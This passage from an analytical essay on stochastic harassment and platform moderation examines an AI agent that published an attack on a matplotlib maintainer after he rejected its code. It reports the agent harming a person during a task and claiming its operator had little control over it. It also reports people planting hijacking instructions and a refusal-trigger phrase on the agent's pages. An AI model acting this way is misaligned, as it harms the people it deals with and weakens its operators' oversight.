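Studies of what happens after a particular statement are more useful here. Brookings' *Gender-based online violence spikes after prominent media attacks* examines three occasions when a prominent man publicly criticised a female journalist. Researchers from New York University and the International Women's Media Foundation collected tweets that mentioned each woman in the days before and after, and scored them for harmful language with the Perspective tool. Harmful language in mentions of Taylor Lorenz, then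 at the *New York Times*, rose by 115% after the Fox News host Tucker Carlson mocked her and by 144% after the journalist Glenn Greenwald criticised her on Twitter. It rose by 65% in mentions of Virginia Heffernan, whom Carlson also criticised.

These increases are large and concern named people, so this is the closest available evidence on accusations like MJ Rathbun's. They are increases in the proportion of tweets that were harmful, so the number of harmful tweets could have risen even more if the women were also mentioned more often. But the researchers chose three cases in which they already knew of an attack, and had no comparison group. Carlson was responding to a tweet by Lorenz about being harassed, which might have drawn abuse even if he had not discussed it on television. The method also counted any harmful tweet that mentioned the woman, so a tweet that defended Lorenz and insulted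 Carlson could have been counted.

Economists have made a more serious attempt to separate cause from coincidence, though for attacks on a group. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) found that Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted more xenophobic tweets by his followers, and more anti-Muslim hate crimes, over the following days. A news event could have prompted both the tweets and the crimes. In an interview with The Arab American News, Müller described a test that used Trump's golf outings, which influenced when he tweeted but were presumably otherwise unrelated to hate crime. The part of his tweeting that golf explained still predicted anti-Muslim sentiment.

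Müller and Schwarz also compared counties, using early adoption of Twitter at the 2007 South by Southwest festival to isolate differences in Twitter use that should be unrelated to local prejudice. They found that greater use led to more anti-Muslim hate crime after the 2016 primaries. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main results, including a 32% rise in hate crimes for each standard deviation increase in Twitter use. This replication shows that the calculations are sound, but it can't show that golf or the festival influenced hate crime only through Twitter. Müller and Schwarz do not go as far as holding Trump or Twitter responsible for the crimes.

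Together with the timing in the Trust and Safety Council case, where New America found that the swarm began within minutes of the amplifiers' posts, this is fairly good evidence that a public statement can increase abuse. But all the speakers were famous, and an agent's blog post normally starts with very few readers. None of the studies gives a value of q for such a post.

### Causes in a single case

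Critics of the concept of stochastic terrorism object that nobody can use it to prove what caused a particular attack. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo made this argument in City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie* after a writer in *Scientific American* linked his work to the 2022 hammer attack on Paul Pelosi, the husband of then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Rufo had discussed drag queen story hours on Tucker Carlson's programme that night. He replied that there was no evidence the attacker had watched it, and that his reporting had never mentioned Nancy Pelosi.

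Rufo is right about that case. Even a well-established increase in risk across an audience isn't evidence about a person who may not have been in it. Defenders can answer that the definition was never meant to explain individual attacks, just as an earthquake model doesn't predict the next earthquake, but then they can't use the term to blame a speaker for a specific crime, which is its most popular use. That requires separate evidence, as when Williams named Beck.

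Harassment of a named person usually leaves better evidence. The messages go to the accused person and often repeat the accusation. There may be hundreds of them, so a researcher can compare the days before and after the accusation, which is impossible with one shooting. For someone as obscure as the housing clerk, an increase from no messages to several hundred is clear almost without statistics. It can still be hard to tell which account prompted the harassment, as it was for Elise, the musician in Marwick's study.

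Rufo's further claim that people apply the label only to the right is too strong. The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij include a case involving a left-leaning civil rights group, and a columnist at the conservative site Townhall has called the concept useful. The left-wing philosopher Ben Burgis, quoted in *Queer Theory, Political Economy, and Life Beyond the State* (2024), makes the complaint more convincingly. He says he has never seen anyone apply the theory consistently, because people blame heated rhetoric for violence when they dislike the speaker and become careful about causation when they don't.

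### Legitimate criticism

A concept that covers any statement likely to provoke abuse will also cover a lot of valuable speech. Greenwald made a similar point when an NBC producer asked him about the Lorenz findings. He answered that prominent journalists are not exempt from criticism, according to The Post Millennial's *Glenn Greenwald slams study claiming he caused Taylor Lorenz to be targeted*.

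Hamm and Spaaij's book includes the case of Floyd Corkins, who tried to carry out a mass shooting at the Family Research Council in 2012. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center listed it as an anti-gay group. Angove argues that if the listing was accurate, calling it stochastic terrorism would make it impossible to describe a hateful group as hateful without becoming a kind of terrorist. Whistle-blowers and journalists would run the same risk. Angove therefore proposes counting an attack as stochastic terrorism only if the speech that inspired it demonised the target in a false or misleading way.

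This protects truthful critics, but someone then has to decide what is true, and Angove admits that much political speech is exaggerated or contested. The proposal is meant as theory, not as a rule for officials to enforce. It is also hard to apply to AI agents. An agent that hallucinates a crime makes a false accusation, which seems to satisfy the condition, but elsewhere Angove has in mind falsehoods that are not told by mistake.

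The calculation also doesn't depend on whether a post is true. An accurate post about a negligent landlord might produce as many threats as an invented one about a housing clerk, if both reach the same number of readers and make them equally angry. But other tenants may need the warning about the landlord, which can justify some risk to his safety, while the false story about the clerk benefits nobody.

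## How an agent differs from a human instigator

A false accusation would be equally dangerous to the person accused whether an agent or a human made it, provided the same people read and believed it. An agent might still be a worse instigator, for example because it can accuse more people or because it loses nothing when it gets the facts wrong. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is the best real case for testing such claims, and much of what people fear from agents did not happen in it.

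### How readers reacted

In the first few days, before the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent, based on his impression of the comments he had seen rather than a count. He attributed this to the agent's emotionally compelling writing and the impossible amount of work needed to check every claim one reads. Some of these commenters may have agreed that matplotlib should accept good code from anyone without believing the agent's personal attack on Shambaugh as insecure. The objection he chose to answer was of this kind: if the code was good, why not merge it?

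Opinion seems to have been much more one-sided on GitHub, where people could see the whole exchange. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* lists 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down on the agent's comment, though this count is unverified.

Many readers were hostile to the agent. In a Hacker News discussion that began with a comment by japhyr, several people called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and one wrote that a human who behaved that way would deserve a punch in the mouth. Another thought AI users in general "should fear verbal abuse and shame". Someone replied that this was ironic, given what the agent had done.

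Others tried to sabotage the agent. According to a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, people filled its GitHub pages with instructions meant to hijack it and with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. "Frankly it's the humans who are scaring me most here," the commenter added. In one pull request, someone demanded that the agent delete its criticism of Shambaugh or lose access to OpenRouter, a service that supplies language models.

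If MJ Rathbun had been a person, this would have looked a lot like a pile-on against the accuser, like the one Elise went through after criticising a restaurant. But the only person the messages could frighten was the operator, who was anonymous, so strangers had no name or home address to use. Some readers tried to work out who it was. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't think "a witch hunt" would be productive. This was wise as well as decent, since amateur detectives could easily have picked the wrong person.

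The agent published an apology within about two days of the attack. It may have been following a suggestion in a comment it had read, whereas an apology from a human might suggest shame or fear of further criticism. A Hacker News user described leaving the agent a constructive comment that told it to apologise, and being surprised when it more or less did. After apologising, the agent went back to submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. It ran for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh had to ask the operator to shut it down.

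### Whether Shambaugh suffered a pile-on

Shambaugh did not suffer a pile-on. A few people mocked him in the comments on his blog, including one who called him "Scott Sham", and others disputed his decision. But he has not described a flood of hostile messages, and he found the public response largely supportive. He told Weiss (2026), in the interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, "This didn't bother me personally." He had been less calm in February, when he wrote on Hacker News that the situation had "completely upended my life", though he did not expect lasting damage.

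His technical knowledge spared him the fear that targets usually feel first. He had identified the author as an AI agent, so he didn't read 1,100 angry words about himself as the work of an obsessive stranger who might come to his house. He had used similar software on his own computer and knew roughly what it could do. He had also frozen his credit records and removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, which left less for anyone to find. He told Weiss he had been lucky as well, because the agent's website identified it as an AI and its writing didn't sound human.

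Shambaugh also responded quickly. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, which he published on 12 February, hoping to "smother the reputational poisoning with the truth". He believes this worked, and the pattern of comments fits, since the agent's supporters had mostly come from links to its blog rather than to his. But people who followed a link to his blog may already have been inclined to sympathise with him, so the pattern can't show how many minds he changed.

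Replying was also risky. MJ Rathbun's blog had no large following, and much of the wider discussion began from Shambaugh's post, so he played much of the amplifier's role in Marwick's model himself. This turned out well because most new readers saw the accusation together with his answer. Many of the Korean Twitter users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had found that replying only gave their critics more material, and few of them could have explained themselves to an audience as large and technically knowledgeable as his.

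### The false quotations in Ars Technica

Two days after the attack, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about it, Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, which attributed to Shambaugh sentences he had never written. It quoted him as warning that communities "will need tools and norms" as it gets harder to separate human intent from machine output. The site withdrew the article the same day. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher later apologised to Shambaugh and confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated quotations.

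Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools from copying its pages, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his post and made up plausible quotations instead. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* gives a different explanation from Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and asked an experimental tool, based on Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from the post. The tool refused, he thinks because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and copied it into his notes as Shambaugh's own words. He did not check it against the blog.

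If Edwards is right about the refusal, a precaution against harassment led indirectly to the false quotations. The quotations did Shambaugh little direct harm. A Slashdot commenter defended them as accurate summaries of his views, and the ones about agents and reputation are close to things Shambaugh had written. But the site had a written policy against publishing AI-generated material as its own reporting, and the original post was easy to check.

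Some people took the retraction to mean that the story of the agent's attack was untrue, so Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to state the specific reason for it. After *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's posts, a reader asked what percentage of the people who read the Ars Technica article would ever see that the site had withdrawn it. One could fairly ask the same about any false accusation, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

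### Machine readers

Edwards's mistake began when software read a web page for him. A machine reader is a search tool, chatbot or other agent that reads an accusation and may repeat it without a human judging whether it is true. Even an accusation that hardly anyone reads can reach a machine reader, which may repeat it months later to someone who asks about the target.

In his first post, Shambaugh expected that a person who searched for his name and found the attack would be confused, and would probably ask him about it or look at the discussion on GitHub. He was less confident about a chatbot asked by a future employer to review his job application. It might find the attack and report that he was "a prejudiced hypocrite". The employer would then see the conclusion without the odd website, the angry tone or the author's admission that it was an AI, all of which might have made a human reader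 suspicious.

He later asked several chatbots to research his situation. Their safety filters often ended the conversation at once, which he took as a sign that the big AI companies were regulating their products. Two readers suggested instead that the cause was a test phrase people had scattered around the agent's GitHub pages, which would have stopped any Anthropic model that went there to investigate. This could explain refusals by Claude but not by other companies' chatbots. Whatever the cause, the conversations that ended early don't show what a chatbot would tell an employer.

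An error by Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above some search results, is better evidence that machine readers can produce accusations. In September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. Hunter Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question. CBS News found that on the evening after the shooting, AI Overview identified Kozak as the FBI's person of interest. Google suggested that its systems might have misread web pages or missed context. If so, the tool may have created a false accusation from pages that contained none. By the next morning, the summary no longer appeared for the same search.

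### Crowds pointed at the wrong person

Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, was also wrongly linked to Kirk's killing. According to Futurism, the accusation began when an account impersonating a Fox television station in Reno, Nevada, posted his name and photograph. As the claim spread, users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, whether it was true. Grok cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", named Mallinson as the alleged suspect and called him a registered Democrat from Utah, according to an analysis by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard stored in the AI Incident Database.

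Those news organisations had not identified him. Mallinson told reporters he was "shocked" by the thousands of posts calling him the culprit, according to NDTV. The fake television station had started the rumour, so some of those posts would have appeared without Grok, but the available figures don't show how many. Grok falsely confirmed the rumour to people who were trying to check it. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. Grok eventually corrected itself, but the wrong name and face were already circulating.

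On 7 January 2026, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in videos of the shooting, and users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, which produced an AI-generated face. Software can't recover a face that the camera never recorded. Hany Farid, an expert on digital images quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), explained that these tools tend to hallucinate facial details, so the image can be sharp but have nothing to do with the real person.

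Lead Stories (2026) traced the pictures to screenshots of the masked officer. One X user shared a picture as the killer's face and asked, "Has anyone seen this guy?" The face soon circulated with the name Steve Grove, though NPR could not determine where the name came from. By the next morning, people were attacking the Facebook page of Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. Others directed their anger at Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, whose newspaper suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. Neither man had any connection with the shooting. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, also concluded that the images were fake and that the man they showed was not Grove.

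The attack on Steven Grove's page was closer to a pile-on than anything that happened to Shambaugh, but humans drove it at nearly every stage. They asked Grok for the face, wrote the captions, shared the pictures and sent the abuse. Humans also started the rumour about Mallinson and asked Grok about it. These cases show that crowds will act on false AI output, but they aren't examples of an agent choosing a target. An agent assigned to cover breaking news could still make the same errors and publish them without anyone asking.

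### Cost, research and speed

Shambaugh argues for treating agents differently mainly because of scale. He wrote that one malicious person could previously ruin a few lives at a time, whereas one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands. His own case supports the idea that agents reduce the effort required, since the operator apparently did very little. However, the agent attacked only one person, and nobody has disclosed what the computing cost.

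It is still a prediction that agents will harass thousands of people rather than one, and Matias was still asking for examples of agent harassment in November 2026. The prediction is plausible because running a second copy of an agent takes little extra work, and many posts with small audiences can add up to a lot of threats. But a person can write an angry tweet in a minute, and tweets started most of the pile-ons that researchers have studied. Agents save the most effort on long accusations tailored to one person, which used to require someone with a serious grudge.

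MJ Rathbun searched through Shambaugh's past over a trivial code change, which few people would have bothered to do. But determined humans can dig deeper, as the forum members did when they tried to calculate how much the writer Nicole spent on coffee. Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack was "pretty sloppy". He worries more about agents that could link someone's reused usernames across sites and discover a secret that might be used for blackmail. That is a reasonable inference from what the tools can do, but MJ Rathbun did nothing so sophisticated.

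There is stronger evidence that agents are faster, since this one researched and wrote the attack within about two hours. Its speed made little difference in this case because Shambaugh could publish his answer the next day. A few hours matter much more during breaking news, when people want a name before the police have one. But humans also act quickly then. The account impersonating the Reno television station named Mallinson before Grok did.

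### Persistence

MJ Rathbun was active almost continuously for 59 hours, which is good evidence that an agent can keep working when a person would have to sleep. It isn't evidence of persistent harassment, because the agent wrote two posts about the dispute, apologised and moved on to other projects. Human attackers have persisted for far longer, as they did with Nicole.

An agent could be much more persistent than a human if its instructions or notes kept bringing it back to the same person. MJ Rathbun had planned to watch for Shambaugh's reaction and document future incidents. An agent could also act in private. As japhyr pointed out, another agent might do the same research as MJ Rathbun and then email the maintainer's colleagues and employer, where no outsider would see it. Both possibilities are inferred from what agents can do, and neither occurred in the matplotlib case.

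Shambaugh observed that the post stayed online after the apology, though a news report in the AI Incident Database describes it as "now-removed". Deleting a post doesn't remove other people's copies, whether the author is an agent or a human.

### Traceability and reputation

The agent left a trail, although Shambaugh wrote that attacks like this come with "zero traceability". Outsiders could download its GitHub activity and reconstruct when it had worked, which is more than most anonymous humans reveal. The operator was harder to find. Shambaugh told Weiss that someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and might still fail. Finding an anonymous human would take the same steps, so an agent doesn't necessarily make its operator harder to identify.

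An agent makes it harder to establish who decided to attack. The person behind a human's account is usually the author of its posts, but investigators who find the person behind an agent still need to learn whether that person ordered the post, approved it or never saw it. The months of uncertainty over MJ Rathbun are evidence of this difference, though from only one case.

The argument about reputation is that people usually have something to lose by lying. Shambaugh cited Ars Technica as an example of this system working. Its readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments on its statement, and both the editor and the reporter apologised. But when readers condemned MJ Rathbun, the agent had no job or friendships at stake, and the operator's only response was to tell it to be more professional.

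In a GitHub comment, the agent made a version of this argument in its own defence. It wrote that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee who behaves badly, but an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". This was wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off, as MJ Rathbun's eventually did. But a shutdown only prevents further posts. It doesn't deter an agent as the prospect of disgrace deters a journalist, and the operator can start another agent under a new name. Shambaugh doubts that an agent with a rewritten personality would count as the same one.

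The contrast is much weaker when the human accuser is anonymous. Someone posting from a disposable account also has little reputation to protect, and the person who impersonated a television station in Reno evidently wasn't worried about losing theirs. Agents differ most from people who make accusations under their own names, such as Elise, who became more cautious after her pile-on. That kind of fear protects potential targets, but it also silences honest critics. An agent without it could in principle expose a powerful wrongdoer whom everyone else was afraid to name.

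### Followers and simulated crowds

MJ Rathbun's clearest disadvantage was its lack of followers. Longterm Wiki dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January 2026, ten days before it submitted the code to matplotlib, whereas the amplifiers in Marwick's study already had large audiences. Not all AI systems have this weakness, since Grok answers questions on X in front of crowds that have already gathered.

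An operator might try to compensate for an agent's lack of followers with a swarm, many agents that pose as separate people and act together. Shambaugh warns that swarms could drown out real people. A swarm could overload a target's inbox by itself, as happened on a smaller scale to the reader who described a stalker's 300 bots. It might also attract real people by making an accusation look popular, which is plausible because high share counts increased outrage in experiments by Puryear and colleagues.

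Other findings suggest that faking a crowd convincingly may be difficult. Supportive replies alone had no significant effect in the experiment by Blackwell and colleagues. A few dozen bots might do no better, though the same may not be true of thousands. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah told reporters after Kirk's death that Russia and China had bots trying to encourage violence, but the remarks CBS News quoted contain no evidence of how many people those bots persuaded. The case that swarms endanger individual targets therefore rests mostly on argument, with some indirect support from research on humans.

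### Credibility

It is unclear whether people believe an accusation less when they know it came from an AI. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan. Some readers took MJ Rathbun's side even though the agent was open about being an AI, which fits this view. But many others dismissed the agent because it was an AI, and one Hacker News reader complained that people had ignored its grievance for that reason.

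These reactions may be compatible. Sundar was explaining why people believe AI tools that answer questions about the news, and Grok had no obvious stake in who had shot Kirk. MJ Rathbun was a party to the dispute, complaining about how a project treated agents like itself, so readers had no reason to think it was neutral. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that calmly names the wrong suspect is more dangerous than an agent that openly pursues a grievance. An experiment could test this by showing people the same accusation from human and AI authors, with and without a personal stake.

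An agent can also avoid the question by not disclosing that it is an AI. Shambaugh recognised MJ Rathbun as an AI partly by its writing, and he expects that clue to become much less reliable.

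## How platforms detect and moderate pile-ons

Social media companies mostly moderate one item at a time. A program or a human reviewer compares a post with the rules and decides whether it can stay. This works for a death threat, but much of the harm in a pile-on comes from the number of messages and from an earlier post that prompted people to send them.

The case of Carlos Maza, a video producer at the news site Vox, shows the gap. *Reading Mean Comments to Subvert Gendered Hate on YouTube* (Sparby, 2021) recounts Maza's complaint that fans of Steven Crowder, a conservative YouTuber with a large following, had published Maza's personal details in 2018. Maza shared a screenshot of some of the hundreds of texts he had received, which said "debate steven crowder". A moderator would have had no reason to object to any one of these texts, and YouTube could not have removed them because they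 went to his phone. Crowder had also directed homophobic and racist slurs at Maza in several videos. A reviewer could judge those videos individually, but Maza accused YouTube of failing to enforce its rules on them.

### Response videos and their audiences

Lewis, Marwick and Partin studied YouTube response videos, in which one user argues against another user's video. Creators often present these videos as debate, while the people they criticise describe them as vehicles for harassment. The researchers closely analysed 15 of the videos and found that they often gave viewers a "blueprint for harassment", which explained why the target was wrong and why harassing them would be justified.

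The creators presented themselves as defenders of enlightened discussion and their targets as irrational and immoral. They addressed viewers as people who shared values that the target had violated, much as in Marwick's model. Viewers then acted on the blueprint through YouTube's ordinary social features. Someone who reviews only the video sees an argument, and someone who reviews only the responses sees many separate rude remarks, so both would miss that the video had given people a reason to make those remarks.

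The pattern is also recognisable in MJ Rathbun's post, which presented a personal attack as the defence of a principle. A close reading of fifteen videos can't establish how often response videos lead to harassment or how many viewers would have attacked the target anyway.

YouTube moved some way towards judging patterns in 2019, when it announced penalties for repeated behaviour across several videos or comments, "even if any individual video doesn't cross our policy line", according to TechRadar's *YouTube to ban 'veiled or implied threats' under new harassment policy rules*. Channels that repeatedly came close to breaking the policy could lose the ability to earn money. Under this approach, YouTube judges a creator's videos together but does not link them to what the audience does after watching them.

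Researchers who build detection software have faced the same limitation. *Analyzing and learning the language for different types of harassment* (2018) describes classifiers for five kinds of abusive tweet, including sexual, racial and political harassment. People labelled each training tweet in isolation, although the researchers acknowledged that a sequence of such tweets can amount to harassment and make someone fear for their safety.

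In *Online Harassment*, Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023) surveyed American internet users about how harmful they considered different kinds of harassment. Participants rated repeated harassment as more harmful than a single incident, but harassment by a group as no worse than harassment by one person. They may have found it hard to imagine a thousand hostile messages from a one-line description. The harm may also come from repetition, however many people are responsible, and a pile-on feels repetitive to its target.

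### What the platforms prohibit

Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit and Twitch prohibit users from inciting others to harass someone. The rules appear in Meta's *Bullying and harassment*, YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), Twitch's *Community Guidelines* and a report that Reddit filed under a California law on terms of service.

| Platform | What counts as incitement | What moderators may need to establish | Exceptions and special protection |
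|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Calling for harassment or stating an intention to take part | For some posts, confirmation from the target that the content is unwanted | More protection for minors and private adults, less for public figures |
| YouTube | Encouraging coordinated abuse of an identifiable person, on or off YouTube | That the content encourages abuse | Stricter rules about minors; possible exceptions for debate about powerful people |
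| X | Encouraging others to harass people or target them with abuse | Sometimes the target's own account | No action against criticism of institutions, practices and ideas |
| Reddit | Encouraging others to menace, abuse or follow someone around the site | For other conduct, that it would discourage a reasonable person from taking part | Strong disagreement and downvoting are allowed |
| Twitch | Inciting viewers to abuse someone, on or off Twitch | In unclear cases, a sign from the target that the behaviour was unwanted | Streamers who try in good faith to remove abuse by others are not suspended |

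These bans are easiest to apply when a post contains an explicit request to harass someone. YouTube's examples of banned content include publishing someone's phone number and telling viewers to "call and leave messages until they pick up". The attack on Scott Shambaugh contained no such request, at least in the passages he quoted, and neither did the invented post about the housing clerk, so most of these bans would not clearly apply to either.

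Twitch's policy comes closest to covering an accusation that doesn't ask anyone to act. It warns streamers that "unwanted focus or attention can encourage others to escalate their behavior into abuse". Twitch can suspend a streamer who insults someone while showing that person's channel, because viewers often join in. In exceptional cases, it may also suspend someone before any violence occurs, based on their influence, their recklessness and how many threats are continuing. This is close to the reasoning behind stochastic harassment, though Twitch reserves it for cases where violence is highly likely. The approach also suits live broadcasts, because a streamer can watch the audience react and ask people to stop, while a blogger may never see the messages readers send to the target.

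Some rules apply to the accusation itself. If a private adult reports a negative claim about their character or ability, Meta removes it, with exceptions for criminal allegations and business reviews. If MJ Rathbun had posted on Facebook that Shambaugh was insecure and prejudiced, Shambaugh could probably have used this rule to have the post removed. The exception for criminal allegations presumably exists so that people can report crimes, but it also covers some of the accusations most likely to enrage a crowd, such as the false claim that Michael Mallinson had killed Charlie Kirk.

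A target's status can also change during a pile-on. Meta counts people who receive substantial news coverage as public figures. Since 2021, it has given more protection to those who become famous involuntarily, and *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) mentions human rights defenders and journalists. But these adults still don't get the protection against negative character claims that private adults get. If a pile-on against a clerk makes the national news, she could lose that protection while she is still being harassed.

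### Rules about crowds

Meta is unusual in having rules for mass harassment as well as for individual posts. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a set of slides from an internal policy meeting, shows how the company developed them. Staff proposed judging an attack by who was behind it, how coordinated they were, what they posted and whom they targeted. Each factor could have a low, medium or high impact. For coordination, a crowd with no evidence of it was low, one responding to calls to action was medium, and a covert network was high.

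The company announced the resulting policy that October in Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021). According to Adweek's *Facebook Adds to Policies on Bullying, Harassment*, the policy lets moderators remove messages in a coordinated attack on someone at heightened risk of offline harm, even if each message would be acceptable on its own. In the current version, people at heightened risk include minors, election officials, human rights defenders and victims of violent tragedies. It protects other people only when a directed attack reaches personal spaces such as their inbox or profile and the messages either break the rules for private individuals or are objectionable and based on a characteristic such as race. Meta also disables accounts in state-run or otherwise hostile networks that take part in mass harassment, whoever the target is.

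These rules address the problem of judging one message at a time, but they would have done little to protect a volunteer programmer or a housing clerk. Neither belongs to a group the rules list, and a few hundred people who happen to read the same post have not obviously been "directed" to do anything.

Reddit also regulates behavior beyond the individual post, because its users belong to separate communities. Its 2024 content policy, included in a later filing, prohibits users from interfering with communities they don't belong to and from "instigating harassment", for example by revealing personal information. ADL reports that Reddit opened conduct proceedings over interference with some Jewish communities after their moderators asked for help. Such a rule can deal with brigading, but it is less useful when readers arrive individually from all over the internet.

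Requiring proof of intent would make pile-ons harder to detect and moderate. *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) argues that a perpetrator's intentions are "almost impossible to confirm" online, and that researchers therefore define harassment by how the target or a third party understands it. Reddit's test is similar: it considers what would discourage a reasonable person, so moderators can apply it to an agent without deciding whether the agent meant harm. But people disagree about what counts as harassment, so platforms still have to decide whose reaction counts. The same paper analyses that disagreement using more than 26,000 crowdsourced responses.

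### Why fake-account detectors miss real crowds

Platforms have had more practice at catching people who run many accounts under false identities. Investigators can look for accounts that were created at the same time, share a device or internet address, or post identical text within seconds of each other. Finding one account helps investigators find the rest, so a platform can remove the whole network. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* describes how Facebook applied its work on such networks to brigading.

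A crowd of real people leaves few of these traces. Its members use their own long-established accounts, write in their own words and may never have spoken to one another. They do post at about the same time, but people can do that without coordinating, as football fans do after a goal. The Korean Twitter users Kim and colleagues interviewed mostly joined disputes because someone they followed was already complaining, which doesn't require a plan.

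Facebook's staff acknowledged in the 2021 slides that they had no "broadly accepted method of detecting or measuring brigading when it occurs". Outside experts told them that directed and spontaneous attacks would be hard to tell apart, partly because one attack can be both. A few people may coordinate in a private group while thousands of others see the attack and join in sincerely.

Thomas and colleagues point out that spam and fraud depend on money, so a company can reduce both by disrupting the payments. Security teams can't use this usual deterrent against people who harass strangers out of moral anger, because those people don't need to be paid.

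A fake-account detector might well catch an operator who runs a thousand agents posing as angry citizens. It would not have caught MJ Rathbun, which published under one name and said it was an AI. If readers had attacked Shambaugh, the detector would not have caught them either, because they would have been real people.

### Detecting calls to harass

Software can search for posts that call on people to attack someone. Usually, people label a collection of posts as calls to harass or not, then train a model on those labels to estimate how likely a new post is to be one. The platform removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a reviewer. *A large-scale characterization of online incitements to harassment across platforms* (Aliapoulios, Take and colleagues, 2021) examines these incitements separately from the abuse that may follow. A moderator who finds a call early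 may be able to protect the target by acting before anyone answers it.

Calls to harass are rare, so even a detector that sounds accurate can send reviewers mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical platform scans a million posts, of which 100 are real calls to harass. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would catch 90 calls and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged post in 100 would be a real call. If the model still found 90% of the calls but wrongly flagged only one harmless post in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be correct.

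Reddit's filing gives some idea of the workload, though it covers harassment of all kinds. In the last three months of 2023, Reddit's users, moderators and software flagged about 6.2 million posts, comments and private messages, not counting chat, as possible harassment. Reddit removed about 535,000, or roughly 9%, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same items. Volunteer moderators and the filters they had set up removed many more under their own communities' rules, so the rest were not all false alarms.

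About 45 million users saw at least one item that Reddit later removed. Items that ordinary users had reported made up 15% of the removals but 76% of the views. Widely read posts are more likely to attract a report, and Reddit counted an item as reported by a user even if the software had flagged it too, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the software was missing the most damaging posts.

Reddit users who appealed against a three-day suspension for harassment succeeded in 16% of cases. This suggests that mistakes are fairly common, but 16% is not the error rate for all such suspensions, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. These figures don't show how many of the items belonged to pile-ons, because Reddit counted only items and accounts.

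Automated filters make many of their mistakes because they miss context. *The Report Button is Just for Decoration* (Zhong, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study in which sentences containing "gay" or "queer" were labelled offensive even when their meaning was positive. The paper warns that filters can punish people who speak out about the abuse they receive. They could easily do the same to someone who quotes a call to harass in order to condemn it.

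A classifier that looks for explicit calls to harass someone would miss a bare accusation like MJ Rathbun's. Training it to flag harsh claims about named people would catch that post but also flag a lot of legitimate criticism.

### Predicting targets and spotting surges

A platform can also try to predict who will be attacked. It could train a model on videos or communities that people had raided and similar ones they had left alone, then score new material using differences in subject matter, earlier disputes and links from hostile forums. For someone like the housing clerk, a link from a hostile forum is probably the most useful warning. If her profile has had no visitors for months and someone then posts it on a forum known for harassment, the platform has a reason to watch it.

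Attackers have preferences that a model could learn. Zhong and colleagues cite research finding that users of Kiwi Farms, a forum where people organise harassment campaigns, choose targets for their identity and beliefs as well as their posts. A predictor might therefore learn to treat being transgender, for example, as a risk factor. Offering such a person extra protection could help, but automatically restricting their comments would make them less visible because of other people's prejudice. A predictor trained on past raids would also tend to miss targets whom nobody had heard of the day before the raid.

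Surge detection requires no information about the target's past except how many messages they normally get. The software counts replies from strangers, meaning accounts the target doesn't follow and has never talked to, and compares the count with the usual number. Suppose someone normally receives four such replies an hour. If replies arrived independently, the standard deviation would be two, the square root of four, so 40 replies in an hour would be 18 standard deviations above average. Real replies come in bursts, so a sensible threshold would be higher than this calculation implies. The software also needs a minimum count, or three replies in one afternoon would trigger an alert for someone who rarely hears from strangers. Abdul Rahman's marker for swarms also relies on activity levels.

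This is the most promising way to detect a pile-on that follows a bare accusation, because it works regardless of what the accusation was or whether anyone coordinated the replies. But it doesn't distinguish hatred from congratulations, and someone who announces a new baby or posts a popular joke may also hear from hundreds of strangers. Checking how many of the replies are hostile would help, but it would introduce a classifier's errors, and mild messages like those sent to Maza would still look harmless.

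A surge detector also monitors only its own platform. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research in which creators described abuse moving between platforms in waves. Each company might see a modest increase while the target receives the combined abuse, along with emails and texts that none of the companies can count.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the platform responds. Suppose it mistakes hundreds of friendly replies to a new parent for a pile-on. The parent can ignore a button that limits replies from strangers, but deleting the replies would silence the people who wrote them.

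### Removing or slowing the accusation

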